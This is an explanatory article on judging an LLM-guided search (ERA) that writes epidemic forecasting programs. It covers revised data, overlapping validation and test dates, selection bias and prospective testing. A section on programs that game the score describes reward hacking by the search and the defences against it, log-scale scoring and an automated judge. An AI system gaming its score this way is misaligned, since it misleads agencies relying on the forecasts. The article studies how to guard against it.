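Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on May 1, 2025 for the entire season and said that this ignored possible differences from the data available at the time. Bracher and Funk found that one forecast date, December 28, 2024, accounted for 28% of ERA's total advantage. ERA's mean WIS on that date was 49, compared with 73 for the ensemble. Holiday data are especially prone to revision.

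The revised data probably affected the searches as well as the final scores. In final data, the latest count is as reliable as the older ones, so a search can favour programs that rely heavily on it. Those programs would be at a disadvantage in real time.

ERA also left no gap between its validation and test dates. In the first search, forecasts from the last validation date (November 9) and the first test date (November 16) have three of their four target weeks in common. If the search scored all four horizons, half of the forecasts across the three test dates would be for weeks already used to choose the program.

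This overlap may not have helped ERA much. Where the data had barely changed, its programs would have had the same unfair advantage, but they only matched the ensemble. The overlap still makes the season's results a weaker test of how well six validation weeks predict the following weeks.

### The April comparison

ERA did worse in a separate comparison on three test dates, April 5, 12 and 19, 2025. Aygün and colleagues report these average scores:

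| Forecasts | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| Best recombined program | 11.63 |
| Hub ensemble | 12.85 |
| ERA's regular program for those dates | 14.39 |

The regular program, from one of the 14 searches, was 12% worse than the ensemble, while the recombined program was 9% better. To make the recombined program, ERA first rebuilt eight of the hub's models from their short public descriptions. A language model then compared the rebuilt models in pairs and proposed how to combine their strengths, and ERA ran a new search for each hybrid. The winning hybrid combined an epidemiological model, CEPH-Rtrend_covid, with CMU-climate_baseline, which relies on typical past counts.

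Aygün and colleagues generated 26 hybrids, and 11 of them beat both their parents on the test dates. Across the hybrids, the rebuilt models and some ideas from other AI tools, 14 of ERA's strategies beat the hub's ensemble. All the searches used the same six validation dates, February 22 to March 29. At 2,000 programs each, the searches for hybrids alone would total 52,000 programs.

The 11.63 is also the lowest of more than 35 test scores, and the test covered only three dates. The program that achieved it ranked second on the validation dates, so an agency choosing by validation rank would have used a different one. The test score of the first-ranked program would be a fairer estimate of how well the method can forecast.

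Referee 7 for *Nature* raised several of these points and asked whether the three-week test period explained why the ensemble had beaten ERA's regular program. The researchers replied that they had chosen the period blindly and that it happened to be a relatively poor one for ERA. That may be true, but such a result is also to be expected now and then when each choice depends on six weeks. Three overlapping test dates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

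Referee 7 also asked whether the validation scores had given any sign of which programs would do best. The researchers pointed to the hybrid's second place and said that the validation and test rankings showed the same general trends. This is encouraging, but the March and April dates have the same overlap as the November dates. Rankings based partly on the same outcomes should agree somewhat even if the validation dates could not predict later weeks.

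The referee also asked for a table showing which dates were used for validation and which for testing, and for plots of the forecasts. The referee noted that in quiet periods a program can score well just by predicting a low, constant number with little uncertainty. Aygün and colleagues added the plots, which show much narrower intervals for ERA's programs than for the ensemble. They interpret this as higher precision, but a search would also favour narrow intervals if its six validation weeks had been calm. And the regular program had the worst score of the three, despite its narrow intervals.

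Aygün and colleagues used five language models to compare ERA with simpler searches on a flu forecasting task. With every model, ERA beat the best of 1,000 independently written programs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, ERA reached a WIS of 72.7, against 92.4 for the independent programs. These are validation scores, and each is the best of three runs. They show that ERA is better at lowering the score it optimises, but not how much of the gain would remain on new dates.

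### The prospective follow-up

Google's test of a revised system in the 2025–26 season had none of these ambiguities. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe real-time forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's flu ensemble among the models contributing forecasts that week, well before the season's outcomes were known.

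Martinson and colleagues report that the system's ensembles consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles. The ensembles also ranked first on the leaderboards for all three diseases. RSV was particularly hard to model because there was little past data.

Google changed how it used validation dates in the follow-up. The ERA researchers told *Nature*'s referees that they looked for code that would work across different periods and places for each disease, instead of writing a new program every two weeks. Bracher and Funk point out that the new system also combined several programs, whereas the old one selected a single winner.

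Both changes should reduce overfitting. A program that has to do well in many periods is less likely to be chosen for fitting the quirks of one. Combining programs also makes the forecast depend less on any single program that scored well by luck. But Google made the changes together, so the season's success does not show how much each contributed.

### Programs that game the score

Reward hacking is when a system improves its score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. Unlike ordinary luck, it may persist when more validation dates are added. If a flaw in the score gives bad forecasts good scores on every date, a longer validation period will favor those forecasts more reliably.

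In controlled tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that optimising log-scale scores prevented reward hacking. One likely reason is that large states dominate raw scores. A search using raw scores would keep a revision that slightly improves the forecasts for one large state but makes them much worse for ten small ones, while a search using log-scale scores would reject it.

The log scale can't fix every flaw in a score. For example, a program could still contain the dates of past peaks or settings that suit only the validation period. Martinson and colleagues also used an automated judge during the search to check that programs followed the scientific theory they were meant to implement.

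Unfinished fitting can also distort a score. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) reports a flu experiment in which a language model generated the structures of forecasting models, an inner loop fitted each structure's parameters, and an outer search compared the fitted models. The experiment showed that unless the inner loop comes close enough to its best fit before the comparison, the score does not faithfully measure skill and the outer search overfits it. A structure that is quick to fit could then beat one that would forecast better after more fitting.

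That experiment used longer validation periods than ERA did. It used weekly data on flu-like illness for the US and its ten health regions, with whole seasons for training (2010 to 2017), validation (2018, 2021–22 and 2022–23) and testing (2023–24). Three validation seasons are still a small sample, but each normally includes growth, a peak and a decline.

### Safeguards for an automated search

The most important protection is to keep the test dates out of the search and leave a gap before them. The scores from those dates should not reach the language model, and neither should plots or comments from people who have seen them.

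An agency with five seasons could run the search on the first three, compare ten finalists on the fourth and test the winner on the fifth. If the finalists were equally good and the noise was again 1.5, the best of ten would appear 2.3 points better than it is, compared with 5.2 for the best of 2,000. The fifth season would give an unbiased score for the winner. Aygün and colleagues used a similar layout when they applied ERA to a genomics task. They ran three searches per method on one set of 20,000 cells, chose between the winners on another 20,000, and reported results on six separate datasets.

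Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NeoResearch*, describe an automated search for forecasting models with explicit rules. The search has a fixed budget, chooses the model with the lowest validation error and keeps test data out of all research decisions. It also records failed attempts and doesn't count reused results as new evidence. An agency can use a full record to see how many models were tried, which it can't judge from the best model's score.

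If an agency tests one model, dislikes the result and tries another, it has begun using the test dates to choose a model. When the models are equally good and the noise in each score is 1.5 points, the best of two test scores is too good by 0.8 points on average, the best of five by 1.7 and the best of ten by 2.3. The agency should therefore decide before the search starts how many times it will score models on the test dates, preferably only once, and report every time it does so.

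Someone should also read the winning program's code for signs of overfitting, such as specific dates, state names and unexplained constants like a cap just above last winter's peak. They should also check how it handles missing data. ERA's input data had zeros in place of missing values so that the generated programs would run, and a forecasting program could treat those zeros as weeks without admissions. The ERA researchers read their hybrids' code to confirm that it drew on both parent models, not to check for overfitting.

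A simple test can detect direct leaks of future data. The agency replaces the counts after a forecast origin with random numbers and runs the program again with the same random seed. If the forecast from that origin changes, the program has used future data. The test will not detect a constant that the search tuned to past outcomes, or information about a past season from the language model's training data.

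Prospective evaluation also handles those cases. For a fair test, the agency has to freeze the program, or at least the rules for updating it, beforehand. It should submit one designated forecast each week, since submitting twenty versions and later reporting the best would bring back the original problem.

Hub leaderboards also have a version of this problem, because the leader is the best of many entrants and probably had some luck. A model is much less likely to top three leaderboards by luck. If 30 equally good models entered all three competitions, and luck in one were unrelated to luck in the others, the same model would top all three in only one season out of 900, on average. Google's three results are less independent than this, since they come from one winter and one system, but they are far stronger evidence than ERA's retrospective lead.
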